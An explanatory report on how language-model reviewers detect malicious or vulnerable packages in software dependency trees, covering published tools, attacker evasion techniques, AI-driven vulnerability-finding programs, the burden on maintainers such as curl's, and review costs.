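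However, cutting too much code makes detection worse. MalTotal normally keeps the whole of each function it follows. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the lines that directly affected a sensitive operation, F1 fell from 94.2% to 86.5% on 500 samples. The model seems to need some of the surrounding code, including the programmer's comments, to identify the code's purpose.

In the main test, MalTotal's F1 averaged 93.1% across Python, JavaScript, Java, Go and PHP. Its detection rate ranged from 87.5% for Go to 96.9% for Python. The F1 scores are not directly comparable with those of Ryan and colleagues, because F1 depends on the proportion of malicious packages in the test set. About half the packages in MalTotal's test sets were malicious, except in JavaScript, where just over a third were. The reviewer in the earlier example caught every malicious file and flagged 10 of 93 harmless ones.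 Its F1 would have been 0.95 instead of 0.67 if half of the files had been malicious.

Slicing accounted for only a small part of this accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues turned it off and gave the model whole suspicious files, one at a time, F1 fell by 1 to 3 percentage points. The larger benefit was that the model had much less to read. Together, the search for sensitive operations and the slicing removed 94% of the text in a sample of 2,168 repositories, which makes it practical to scan a very large number of projects.

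Zhao and colleagues ran MalTotal on 120,000 GitHub repositories, a high-risk sample that an earlier project had picked out for anomalies in their popularity. MalTotal flagged 1,553 of them, and two security researchers then checked each one by hand. They rejected 502 as false alarms, mainly legitimate tools that behave like malware, such as programs for controlling a computer remotely. They also set aside 487 that were labeled in their own descriptions as being for security testing, research or collecting malware. The remaining 564 were malicious repositories that nobody had reported before.

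This is good evidence that a model can find unreported malicious code. Of the 564 repositories, 200 were in C or C++, which the main test did not cover. But nobody checked the repositories that MalTotal did not flag, so its detection rate in this search is unknown. The search also covered GitHub projects rather than packages in a registry, and many of those projects may never have been in anyone's dependency tree.

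Noirot Ferrand and colleagues applied a similar idea to their large JavaScript files. Their tool, CASHEWS, first undoes common ways of disguising code and separates modules bundled into one file. It then removes code that cannot affect a sensitive operation and shortens very long names and values. If the result is still too long, the model reads only the three parts that look most relevant.

With these changes for handling large files, scanners using newer models could process between 98.8% and 100% of the files, and the share of malicious files they missed fell to between 16% and 22%. A file counts as processed even if the model saw only three parts of it, and some of the remaining misses occurred because the tool had left out the part containing the malicious code.

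### Reading only what has changed

If somebody has already reviewed a package, a reviewer can save even more work by reading only the changes in each new version. Wyss, Tassio and colleagues tried this in *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm*, a study from the 2025 RAID security conference. Their tool compares the old and new versions, puts the code into a standard form and removes anything that repeats the old version. On average, this left 95.4% less text than the whole package.

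GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both flagged all 209 malicious samples. They also raised false alarms on the 2,000 ordinary updates, 8 from GPT-4o and 75 from Gemini.

Catching all 209 samples is encouraging, but it shows success against only a few kinds of attack. Of the samples, 163 were copies of well-known packages with similar cryptocurrency-mining code added, apparently in one campaign. The other 46 were real malicious updates from past attacks, and 33 of those stole what people typed into web forms.

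Wyss and colleagues then ran the system on new updates to popular npm packages for almost three months, from October 2024 to January 2025. GPT-4o read 7,661 updates and flagged seven. Three were false alarms. The other four were versions of a tool for downloading videos from social media, whose code was completely disguised but not clearly malicious. A person could easily check seven alarms in three months. But the researchers identified no real attack among the updates, so the run is not evidence of how well the system detects attacks.

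Reading only the changes would be a good way to look for attacks like those on debug, chalk and axios, where a single update made a trusted package harmful. But like cargo-vet's exemptions, it leaves the starting version unread, so the reviewer would miss any harmful code already there.

### Screening everything and investigating what looks suspicious

A model given only code cannot determine who wrote it or what a web address in it leads to. An agent with tools can look these things up, but doing so for every package takes too long. Datadog, a company that sells monitoring and security products, therefore uses a cheap model to decide which cases to send to an agent. *From single pull requests to full software packages* (Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues) describes the system, which Datadog calls BewAIre.

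Datadog built BewAIre to check pull requests. A cheap model first reads the changed lines, in chunks if there are many, and classifies them only as suspicious or not. If nothing looks suspicious, the review ends. Otherwise, an agent running a stronger model can open other files in the project, go through earlier changes, examine the author's account and look up dependencies in a database of known vulnerabilities before it gives a verdict.

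On 690 test changes, adding the agent raised accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, from 97.4% to 99.86%. False alarms fell from 17 to none. These percentages correspond to 18 errors before and one after, so the cheap model alone and the complete system each missed one malicious change. The agent reviews only the changes that the cheap model flags, so it can cancel false alarms but can't catch attacks that the cheap model misses.

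The cheap model's misses therefore matter most. After adding the agent, Datadog's engineers adjusted the cheap model to flag code more readily. They also found that it accepted web addresses imitating Datadog's own because it could not look them up, so they added an ordinary program to check for such addresses.

In one attack that BewAIre caught, the cheap model detected that a pull request contained a disguised command to download and run code. The agent then found that the author's account was seven days old and had no followers, which made an innocent explanation very unlikely. The same check could mislead the agent in other cases. Jia Tan had been helping with XZ Utils for more than two years when the backdoor was discovered, so an agent that looked up the account would have found a record of useful work.

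Whole packages were often too long for the agent, so Doutre and colleagues compared several ways of handling them. The best was to give the agent a list of the package's files, their sizes and the locations of functions, and let it open parts as needed. The updated BewAIre detected 95.5% of the confirmed malicious packages in Datadog's collection. Datadog does not give the size of that collection, and says only that the false alarm rate for packages was low. Since the company sells security products, it would help if someone outside it repeated the test.

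BewAIre also monitors npm and PyPI for new versions of packages that Datadog or its customers use. When an attacker published a malicious version of the npm package node-ipc in May 2026, BewAIre flagged it within five minutes, and Datadog informed its customers less than 50 minutes later. Researchers at the company check every package that BewAIre flags as malicious, so the response depended on people as well as the model. This is a single case that the vendor chose to describe, but unlike most of the tests, it involved an attack that was both real and new.

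*CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) describes an investigating agent built from small open models that run on a single graphics processor. A supervisor model plans the investigation, revises the plan as results come in, and gives tasks to two other models. One uncovers disguised code, and the other looks up web addresses and retrieves files that the package would download. The supervisor then writes a report with a verdict.

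CHASE flagged 492 of 500 malicious Python packages (98.4%). It ran out of time on the other eight, but classified them correctly when Toda and Mori ran it again. Of the 2,475 harmless packages it finished, it wrongly flagged 2 (0.08%), both times because it mistook insecure code for malicious code. A typical package took about four and a half minutes, and Toda and Mori suggest running faster scanners before CHASE, much as Datadog does with its cheap model.

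CHASE's detection rate might be lower in practice than it looks, because CHASE reads only part of each Python package. It reads the file that runs when a user installs the package, the file that runs when a program loads it, and any files that the second one loads in turn. An earlier study found that 87.6% of malicious packages start their attack at installation or loading, so CHASE might overlook the other one in eight or so.

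The other feature is web access, which lets CHASE search for reports about a package and consult VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many antivirus companies. In the example that Toda and Mori describe in detail, CHASE learned that seven companies had already flagged a web address in the package. Looking up existing verdicts is sensible, but it isn't the same as reading the code. A new attack would have no verdicts to look up, and Toda and Mori leave testing on unseen malware to future work.

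### Why scores on old malware may not carry over

A model's training data may include an old malicious package or an article about it. The model could then recognise the package without being able to work out what unfamiliar code does. Two of the research teams checked for this by testing their reviewers on packages published after the models' training data ended.

One of these reviewers is PyGuard, which Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*. They collected code that four older scanners had flagged, rightly or wrongly, and used GPT-4.1 to describe it as sequences of actions, such as reading a password file and then sending data. From these sequences they extracted 304 patterns that help separate malicious code from harmless code. PyGuard compares a new package with the patterns. If the match is unclear, GPT-4.1 decides, using similar past cases as reference.

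Guo and colleagues compared PyGuard with GPT-4.1 on its own and with GuardDog, a scanner that applies fixed rules. Zhao and colleagues tested MalTotal with two models on 260 newer packages. The detection rates were:

| Study | Reviewer | Older packages | Newer packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | PyGuard | 99.1% | 94.1% |
| | GPT-4.1 alone | 98.4% | 78.8% |
| | GuardDog | 94.4% | 68.1% |
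| Zhao and colleagues | MalTotal with DeepSeek-V3, Python | 96.9% | 92.6% |
| | MalTotal with DeepSeek-V3, JavaScript | 88.9% | 92.5% |
| | MalTotal with GPT-4o, Python | 97.0% | 91.0% |
| | MalTotal with GPT-4o, JavaScript | 91.9% | 90.4% |

On its own, GPT-4.1 went from missing fewer than 2 in 100 malicious packages to missing about 21 in 100 newer ones. Its memory of past packages probably explains only part of this. GuardDog has no such memory, yet its detection rate fell even further, so the newer attacks must also have differed from the ones its rules were written for. PyGuard's detection rate fell much less than that of GPT-4.1 alone, although its patterns also came from older packages. Showing a model relevant past cases apparently helps it recognise new ones.

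The comparison between these three reviewers is only approximate. Judging by the numbers of misses they report, Guo and colleagues seem to have scored GPT-4.1 by itself on about 1,100 of the newer malicious packages, but PyGuard and GuardDog on about 830.

MalTotal's results changed much less, and one improved. With 130 newer packages in each language, differences of a few percentage points could easily be chance. The newer packages also came from a different collection, and may have been easier or harder for reasons unrelated to their age. The two studies suggest that a reviewer will usually do worse on new attacks, but the drop could range from almost nothing to about 26 percentage points.

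Large collections of malware also contain many copies of the same attack. Guo and colleagues found only 2,283 different pieces of malicious code in 8,543 malicious packages, because attackers often publish the same code under many names. If a reviewer is built with some copies and tested on others, it can score well by recognising attacks it has effectively seen. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues avoided this by removing repeated samples from the same campaign. That may be one reason their miss rates were so much higher than in the other studies, although they also tested only very large files.

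Old malware tends to be small as well. Half of the malicious packages that Ryan and colleagues collected had 36 lines of code or fewer, so a model reading one has little to look at besides the malicious code. An attacker who takes over an established package starts with a large amount of legitimate code and needs to add very little. The 46 historical updates in the study by Wyss and colleagues are closer to this situation, but the sample is small.

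The attacks that are hardest to detect may be missing from the tests. A malicious package is added to a collection only after somebody has caught it, often with a scanner, so the collections contain the kinds of attack that people and scanners tend to find. Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor partly by luck. If there are similar backdoors that nobody has noticed, they are not in any test, so a detection rate of 98% does not apply to them.

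Running a reviewer on newly published packages avoids some of these problems. Guo and colleagues report that PyGuard checked 8,249 new PyPI packages over three months and flagged 233, of which 219 were malicious and missing from the main public databases. PyPI's security team confirmed the 219. Guo and colleagues date this run to between March and June 2024, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-4.1 until April 2025, so either PyGuard used another model then or the date is wrong. In either case, about 94% of its alarms were correct. As with MalTotal's search of GitHub, however, the number of malicious packages it missed is unknown.

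Some misses are easier to predict. Guo and colleagues found that eight of the 19 malicious packages PyGuard missed in its main test contained no malicious code of their own, but each imported another package that did.

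## Harm split across packages or fetched after installation

Suppose a reviewer agent reads the ten packages in the tennis club's dependency tree one at a time and judges each one benign. The tree could still be unsafe, because each verdict covers only one package, and an attacker can arrange an attack so that no single package contains it. The attacker can spread the harmful parts over several packages or have them fetched after installation.

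In the post that linked the attacks on debug, chalk and axios to a North Korean group, AWS says its researchers have seen attackers over the past year split harmful behaviour across packages, make it depend on outside resources, encrypt it, and write code that appears harmless when tested. AWS, which sells its own scanner, gives no figures for how common these techniques are.

Most known malware is simpler. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found no attempt to evade detection in 80.3% of 6,420 malicious npm packages. But their collection, like others, includes only attacks that someone has caught.

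### Behaviour divided among packages

In AWS's example, one package holds encrypted data that looks like configuration, another can decrypt data, and a third fetches and runs the harmful code. In the tennis club's tree, the table of character sets might contain a block of unreadable data, the message encoder might have a decryption function, and the file watcher might have a function that runs other programs. Each of these has innocent uses, so a person or model that read only one of the packages would have no good reason to call it malicious.

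A reader with all three packages could notice how they fit together. More reading can therefore remove this limit, but the reader has to follow data from one package into the next instead of judging each package separately. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly. A tree of *n* packages contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for the tennis club and about 696,000 for the 1,180 components that Black Duck found in an average commercial application. A sensible reviewer would check only the packages that affect one another, but the manifests do not always show which ones do.

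*A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) describes an example, the 2018 attack on the npm package event-stream. A new maintainer added a dependency called flatmap-stream, which later received code for stealing from users of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. When Copay's developers built a release, the harmful code altered a file in a barcode library that Copay also used, and the altered file went into the finished wallet. The barcode library's published code was harmless.

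The attackers had encrypted most of the harmful code, using public text from Copay's own project as the key. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*, the code had no effect in any other environment. Someone reading only flatmap-stream could have seen that it decrypted and ran hidden content, which is odd for a package that processes streams of data. To read that content, they would also have needed Copay's project.

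Nobody caught the attack on event-stream in time, although the package had about two million downloads a week. The first public clue came on 29 October 2018, when a user of another package reported a warning about an outdated function. Another user raised the suspicion of an attack on 20 November, and npm removed flatmap-stream six days later.

### Behaviour that depends on outside resources

Many legitimate programs contact a server when they run, for example to load settings or check a licence. AWS has seen packages that are clean on the registry but take their behaviour from a resource that the attacker controls. As long as the resource is harmless, the package passes review. If the attacker changes the resource, every installed copy can become malicious at once, without a new release.

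A reviewer can see from the source that the package contacts an outside address and what it does with the reply. If the package runs whatever it receives, that alone may be reason to reject it. But the reviewer can't know what the server will send later, because that content may not exist yet.

An agent with web access, such as CHASE, can at least check what the server sends at the time of the review. However, AWS reports that some attackers' servers send a harmless decoy in response to ordinary requests and the real code only to the malware, so an agent could read the downloaded file correctly and still reach the wrong verdict.

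The axios attack of March 2026 also relied on a download. The attackers added a dependency called plain-crypto-js, whose install script fetched a program that let them control the victim's computer remotely. Datadog's *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) reports that the Windows version of this program had a bug that kept the remote control from starting. But the infected computer would download the program again at each login, so the attackers could have supplied a working version later. A careful reader of plain-crypto-js could have found the instruction to download and run something, which was reason enough to reject the package, even though the program itself wasn't there to read.

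### Content that stays encrypted until it runs

Attackers have long disguised code in ways that a patient reader can undo. According to AWS, they now also use strong encryption and keep the key out of the package. The key may come from a server or the computer running the code, or the user may enter it as a licence key.

A reader can still see that the package contains a large unreadable block and code to decrypt and run it. Whether more reading helps depends on where the key is. In the event-stream attack, the key was in the project that used the package, so reading the two together would have been enough to decrypt the block. If the key is on the attacker's server, neither reading the rest of the dependency tree nor using a better model helps, because good encryption reveals almost nothing about the content except its length.

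A verdict such as "unreadable" would be more accurate than "malicious" or "benign" for code the reviewer cannot read. Some developers disguise their code to stop others copying it, so calling it malicious would sometimes be unfair, but the reviewer would be guessing if it called the code benign. The developer installing the package could then decide whether it is worth the risk.

### Code that behaves well under test

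Instead of reading a package, defenders can run it in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can do no damage, and watch what it does. AWS reports that some malicious code first looks for signs of a real developer's computer and does nothing harmful if it finds none, so a package that appears harmless in a sandbox may still be malicious.

Reading the code has an advantage over testing it here, because the check is part of the code. A reader can ask why a date-formatting package needs to know what kind of computer it is on, and can see what the code does in either case. But a reader cannot tell whether a particular computer would pass the check, and the harmful branch may lead only to a download or an encrypted block.

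Malicious code can also stay inactive until it receives a particular input. In March 2025, attackers added a file to the npm package typo-crypto that downloaded malware only after receiving a value with a certain prefix. AWS discovered this at least a year later, while investigating the axios attack. Few people had downloaded the package, so the attackers may have been using it for practice.

Existing tools often miss code of this kind. Guo and colleagues' npm comparison covered 11 tools, most of which do not use language models to reach a verdict. On average, the tools detected about 75% of all the malicious packages, but only 52.7% of those designed to resist analysis. For packages that check their surroundings, the paper gives two different averages, 39.5% and 51.7%. One tool caught every package designed to resist analysis, but it also flagged 86% of the harmless packages.

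### What published reviewers do across package boundaries

Most published reviewers judge one package at a time, and some judge only part of a package. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, for example, asked a model how malicious a single file is. They drew their test files from a collection of 4,884, in which every malicious file contained the harmful code itself.

The npm comparison judged whole packages, but its selection rule probably excluded split attacks. Guo and colleagues kept a package in the malicious set only if at least two of three experts agreed that it performed a recognisable malicious action, and they removed 1,367 packages that failed this test. The rule works well for removing mislabelled packages, but it would also remove a package whose part in an attack looks harmless by itself. A high score on this collection is therefore no evidence that a tool can detect split attacks.

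MalTotal's analysis extends slightly beyond a project's own package, because its model also classifies the functions that the project calls from other packages. The tool stores each result under the package's name, version and function so that it can be reused for other projects. In the main test, it examined 27,746 such functions and marked 694 as sensitive. Zhao and colleagues checked half of the 694 by hand and found four mistakes, but they do not report a similar check of the functions marked as harmless.

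This step raised MalTotal's detection rate by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the programming language. But the model receives only the function's own code, not that of the functions it calls. If the tennis club's mailer called a function in the message encoder, and that function passed the message to another function that sent it to a stranger, the model might detect nothing sensitive. MalTotal also cannot follow data from one programming language into another. Zhao and colleagues state that attacks through malicious dependencies are outside MalTotal's scope, so the summaries help it judge a project's own code rather than its dependency tree.

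A stronger model alone might not solve this. Ryan and colleagues, summarising earlier research, report that language models can analyse an isolated piece of logic but fail when they must track data across several functions, files or systems. That research predates the newest agents, which may do better.

No 2026 evaluation appears to test reviewers on whole dependency trees. The closest is *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks*, in which Tan, Brierley and colleagues (2026) staged seven attacks based on real incidents and tried to reconstruct each one from computer and network logs. One attack, in which several npm packages acted in sequence, left traces in only 51 of 188,270 log records.

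Tan and colleagues combined different logs to recover three of the four steps they expected in that attack: the installation, a download and a connection to an outside server. They did not recover the last step, sending out stolen data, because the packages contained no code for it. A script that the packages downloaded would have carried out any theft.

Across all seven attacks, the program found 48% of the expected steps in the combined logs, but never an unbroken trail from one step to the next. Its rules were deliberately simple, and a manual check suggested that better ones would recover more. The logs only record what happens once the code runs, so the experiment does not measure whether a reader could have spotted the attack before then.

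Researchers could test this directly by planting split attacks in real dependency trees and comparing a reviewer that reads each package separately with one that can follow data between packages. The test would also need harmless trees, because ordinary packages routinely exchange data and a reviewer looking for suspicious combinations might flag many harmless ones.

### One version, one tree, one time

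A verdict on one version of a package does not apply to the next. The security company StepSecurity reports that the first release of plain-crypto-js was a clean copy of a legitimate library, which the attackers published so that the package would not look brand new to scanners. The harmful release followed about 18 hours later, so a reviewer could have correctly called the first release benign, but that verdict would not have covered the second.

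A verdict on a package's own code also does not cover the rest of its dependency tree. The source code of axios 1.14.1, one of the two harmful releases, was identical to that of the previous version. Datadog found that the only meaningful change to its manifest was a new dependency, which axios never used. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026) confirms that both releases added this dependency, plain-crypto-js. As with PromptMink, a reviewer could have caught this attack by reading every package separately, including axios's dependencies. In the event-stream attack, judging even the harmful dependency required knowing which project used it, because the same version of flatmap-stream stole from Copay's users and did nothing in other projects.

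A dependency tree can also change while the package at its top stays the same. Event-stream 3.3.6, released on 9 September 2018, accepted a range of flatmap-stream versions. According to Arvanitis and colleagues, the harmful version in that range appeared on 5 October. A review of the whole tree on 9 September would have stayed accurate for 26 days. After that, a new installation of the same event-stream release could bring in the harmful code.

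The installed copy of a package may differ from the one on the registry. After its install script ran, plain-crypto-js deleted the script and replaced its manifest with a clean one. A reviewer that examined the installed files afterwards would have found no sign of the script.

The tennis club can handle version changes by having the reviewer read the exact package versions in the lockfile and asking for a new verdict whenever the lockfile changes. But the lockfile doesn't record what an outside server will send those packages. If a package relies on such a server, the verdict should include the addresses the package contacts and whether it runs what it receives. The developer can then decide whether to trust the people who control the server.

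## Reading dependencies for accidental security flaws

Even if every package in the tennis club's tree came from an honest author, a programming mistake in one of them could put the club at risk. Suppose the package with the table of character sets freezes when a program looks up a character set with an extremely long name. Anyone who can choose that name can then freeze the program.

Looking for accidental vulnerabilities is different from looking for malicious code. Malicious code usually does something that a legitimate package has no reason to do, such as sending passwords to a stranger, whereas vulnerable code may do exactly what its author intended in every case the author thought of.

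How much a vulnerability matters also depends on who uses the package. The club's mailer always asks for the same character set, so the flaw cannot hurt the club, but an attacker could exploit it in a webmail service that takes the character set's name from incoming messages. A developer can refuse a malicious package, but a useful package with a vulnerability needs a fix, and the fix protects only the people who install it.

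### What the laboratories found in 2026

Language models have quickly become good at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in an academic test, CyberGym, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. It gives companies and open source projects access to the company's Mythos model so that they can look for vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic also scans open source projects itself and reports some of what it finds to their maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, which on 2 November were:

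| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after such a review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without one | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The outside firms had reviewed only about one candidate in six. Maintainers of 680 projects had received 5,087 reports and released patches for about one in eight of them. On 22 May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The patched share doubled in just over five months, but the number of unpatched findings tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

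OpenAI took a different approach with Patch the Planet, which it started in June with the security firm Trail of Bits. Engineers first ask a project's maintainers what help they want, then search for flaws with OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says that engineers reviewed every finding by hand before a maintainer saw it, because the models produce many false positives. The engineers also removed duplicates, reassessed how serious each flaw was and wrote patches. In the first week they opened 64 pull requests and filed 51 issues across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

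OpenAI has also automated much of this work. The company's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (2026) describes a single run that confirmed 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and generated patches for them. Each flaw could let someone with an ordinary account gain greater control of the machine. The run cost $1.2 million in model use, or about $1,270 per flaw.

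Official records show the effect of this searching. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of CVEs (catalogued vulnerabilities) fixed in each Linux kernel release has risen from roughly 500 to nearly 2,000. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 93,450 new CVEs across all software by 9 November, but could credit only 442, about 0.5%, to Anthropic.

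### How many findings have been fixed

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, considers Glasswing's record on fixes a failure. It reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of findings that the company has reported or plans to report. Of the 7,349 entries, 217 were marked "fixed", and Anthropic had sent another 4,866 to maintainers and had yet to send 193, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The rest were duplicates or findings that Anthropic had withdrawn.

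The 217 fixes are few beside the 37,966 candidates partly because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. But 217 is also too low a count of patches. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, compares it with the 629 patches in Anthropic's totals. The higher figure is the better measure because it includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report.

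VulnCheck's stronger evidence is that Anthropic was adding findings far faster than the ledger recorded fixes. Between 8 September and 2 November, the ledger grew by 4,613 entries, but the number of fixed ones rose by only 15. Some of the new reports were only weeks old, however, and Anthropic warns that patches take a long time.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck therefore seems to misread the 1,654 duplicates when it argues that they show other people finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic adds that many of the duplicates had already gone to maintainers, who therefore received the same bug more than once.

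VulnCheck knows of only two CVEs that attackers have exploited among the 442 credited to Anthropic. It takes this as a sign that the flaws are of little use to attackers, but the low number could also mean that people fixed the flaws before attackers could use them.

### What one project received

The maintainers of curl have described in detail what it is like to receive security reports. Curl is a tool for transferring data over the internet, and many programs use its library, libcurl. In September 2025, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that the project was getting three or four security reports a week. By late October 2026, it was getting about ten a day, according to his weekly newsletter.

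Curl then joined OSS Scanner, a service that Anthropic launched in October. Projects that sign up get regular scans, and their maintainers can choose to receive findings that nobody has checked. On 5 November curl received one email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Anthropic's analysis rated one as medium severity and the rest as low.

Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed five findings as low-severity vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and judged three not to be bugs. The last finding was wrong, and its proposed change would have created the vulnerability it described.

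These results differ from Anthropic's figures, in which outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, largely because the firms and the maintainers count different things. The firms count any real bug, even one the maintainer would never fix because, for example, nobody can normally reach the affected code. By a similar standard, 41 of curl's 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability by the maintainers' standard, which they had recently raised.

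Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but far too often classified bugs as vulnerabilities. Earlier in the year, about 43% of vulnerability reports to curl were ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of Anthropic's. Many of the problems were theoretical and had never affected a user. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg describes AI models trying combinations of options that no real program is likely to use, then treating any odd result as a security flaw.

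Exaggerated severity ratings also occur outside curl. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

Even a report that correctly identifies a bug takes time to deal with. Stenberg found the reports too long, and although some of the suggested patches were almost right, people usually had to work out the fix themselves. Nearly two weeks after the email, 11 of the reported bugs were still outstanding.

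Curl's maintainers also can't ignore minor vulnerabilities. If they refuse to issue a CVE for a real one, the reporter can appeal and someone else will issue it. Stenberg writes that all the key maintainers feel overloaded. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Attackers can read these reports too, which gives them slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix, so the maintainers accepted that risk only for less severe flaws.

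### From discovery to the tennis club

If one of Anthropic's scans finds the flaw in the table of character sets, Anthropic may not report it until a security firm has reproduced it, unless the maintainer has asked for unchecked findings. The report may still be delayed after that, because Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report every bug its partners have confirmed.

The maintainer then has to assess the report. Curl's security team has seven experienced people, who usually reply within an hour but may take several days to decide whether a report is valid. A lone volunteer maintaining the table could easily take longer.

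The fix then needs a release. When the curl project received a report of a serious flaw this autumn, it moved its next release a few weeks earlier, to 14 October (Stenberg, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026). The release also fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities, which would otherwise have stayed in users' copies for those weeks.

The fixed table still has to reach the club through the message encoder and the mailer. If the encoder's manifest allows the new version, the club's developer only has to update the lockfile. If it pins the old version, the encoder's maintainer has to publish a release first, and the mailer's maintainer may then have to do the same. Each step depends on a different person noticing the problem and having time to deal with it.

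A fix can take weeks to move even one step down a chain of dependencies. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-17543 (GCVE-0-2026-17543)* (2026) records a flaw in the programming language PHP that was published on 30 July, along with the numbers of the fixed versions. Red Hat (2026), which distributes its own builds of PHP, issued its update for PHP 8.3 on 21 August, 22 days later, and its customers then had to install it.

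Attackers may learn of a flaw before users install a patch for it. According to Anthropic, the usual convention is to publish a vulnerability 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Anthropic's total of 629 patches therefore does not measure how many users are safe, and the company notes that a released patch may not be widely installed.

The tennis club does not always have to wait for every package in between to update. If npm audit flags the vulnerable version, the developer can use npm's override setting to make the encoder use the fixed table, after testing that the two work together. But Anthropic points out that some maintainers release fixes without an advisory. Regular updates would bring in those fixes, though npm audit would miss them.

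If there is no patch yet, the developer can check whether the site uses the vulnerable part of the package. The club's site always requests the same character set, so its developer can safely wait for a patch. The webmail service could reject very long names before they reach the table, or stop using the package.

Large companies can sometimes block an attack for many sites at once. The security company Calif found a critical PHP flaw through Patch the Planet. OpenAI then spent two months coordinating the response with PHP's maintainers and companies such as Cloudflare, which helped prepare protections before the flaw became public. Few flaws in small packages will get that much attention.

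### Whether central audits save work

Central audits have the same appeal as shared reviews, because one fix to the table of character sets helps every project that uses it. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost about $1,270 per flaw, which is cheap given how many people use Linux. Refusing the reports would leave the flaws in place, and Stenberg expects that other people with AI tools would have found many of curl's 45 problems and reported them separately.

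How much an audit helps users depends on the maintainers, many of them volunteers, who have to read the reports and release fixes. Each report takes their time, even if the flaw could never matter in practice. If a flaw becomes public before they can fix it, the audit may leave users worse off for a while.

More checking before a report goes out probably makes a fix much more likely. KIberblick runs a small search in which it verifies every finding and prepares evidence before contacting a maintainer. Of its 120 findings in 15 projects, 80% now have fixes, compared with about 12% of Anthropic's. KIberblick may have had easier projects and flaws, and reports to 15 maintainers are easier to track than reports to 680. Still, the result fits curl's experience that sorting the reports and fixing the flaws was the hard part.

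Patch the Planet moves more of that work to paid engineers, who check the findings and write the patches. This is the better model for volunteer projects, though it can grow only as fast as OpenAI and its partners can supply skilled engineers. Automatic patches could ease that limit, but someone who knows the project still has to judge whether each one is right. OpenAI spent $1.2 million on the Linux kernel, not counting the time the kernel's maintainers need to review 948 patches.

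## The cost and the false alarms of reviewing a whole tree

Reviewing dependencies with a model costs money, and people have to take time to check what the model flags. To compare the two, suppose the tennis club's booking site grows into a product for many clubs, with 1,000 packages in its dependency tree, slightly below the average Black Duck reports for a commercial application.

### What one pass costs

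Doutre and colleagues estimated the cost of reviewing packages of different sizes with BewAIre, Datadog's reviewer. They based the sizes on the top 10,000 npm packages and assumed that the cheap model would clear 95% of packages and send the other 5% to the agent. A package of median size (5,000 tokens) would cost $0.025 to review, and one at the 90th percentile (87,000 tokens) would cost $0.072.

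Reading the booking product's whole tree would therefore cost $25 if every package were of median size and $72 if every package were at the 90th percentile. A real tree has a mix of sizes. If that mix matched the npm packages, the smaller half would cost at most $12.50 and the next 400 packages at most $28.80, for a total of about $41. The 100 largest would add at least $7, and possibly much more.

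The estimate also depends on the cheap model sending few packages to the agent, which costs $0.17 for a median package and $0.69 for one at the 90th percentile. If the cheap model sent every package, the pass would cost between $186 and $724, which is still little for a commercial product.

Other reviewers cost even less. Running MalTotal on 120,000 GitHub repositories cost $338 in model use, or about $0.003 per repository. Much of the saving came from first cutting the code down to slices. For a sample of 2,168 repositories, Zhao and colleagues calculated that reading every source file would have cost $86.25, compared with $5.19 for the slices. These figures exclude the cost of the server that did the slicing.

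IntelGuard, which gives a model experts' explanations of past attacks, cost even less when its developers ran it on PyPI in 2025, according to *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026). SocketAI, which has the model criticise and revise its own report, is at the expensive end of the range. Guo and colleagues give SocketAI's cost in a comparison with their own tool, PyGuard.

| Reviewer | Cost per package | Cost for 1,000 packages |
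|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | $0.0016 | $1.60 |
| MalTotal | $0.0028 | $2.80 |
| PyGuard | $0.023 | $23 |
| BewAIre, median package | $0.025 | $25 |
| BewAIre, 90th percentile | $0.072 | $72 |
| SocketAI | $0.156 | $156 |

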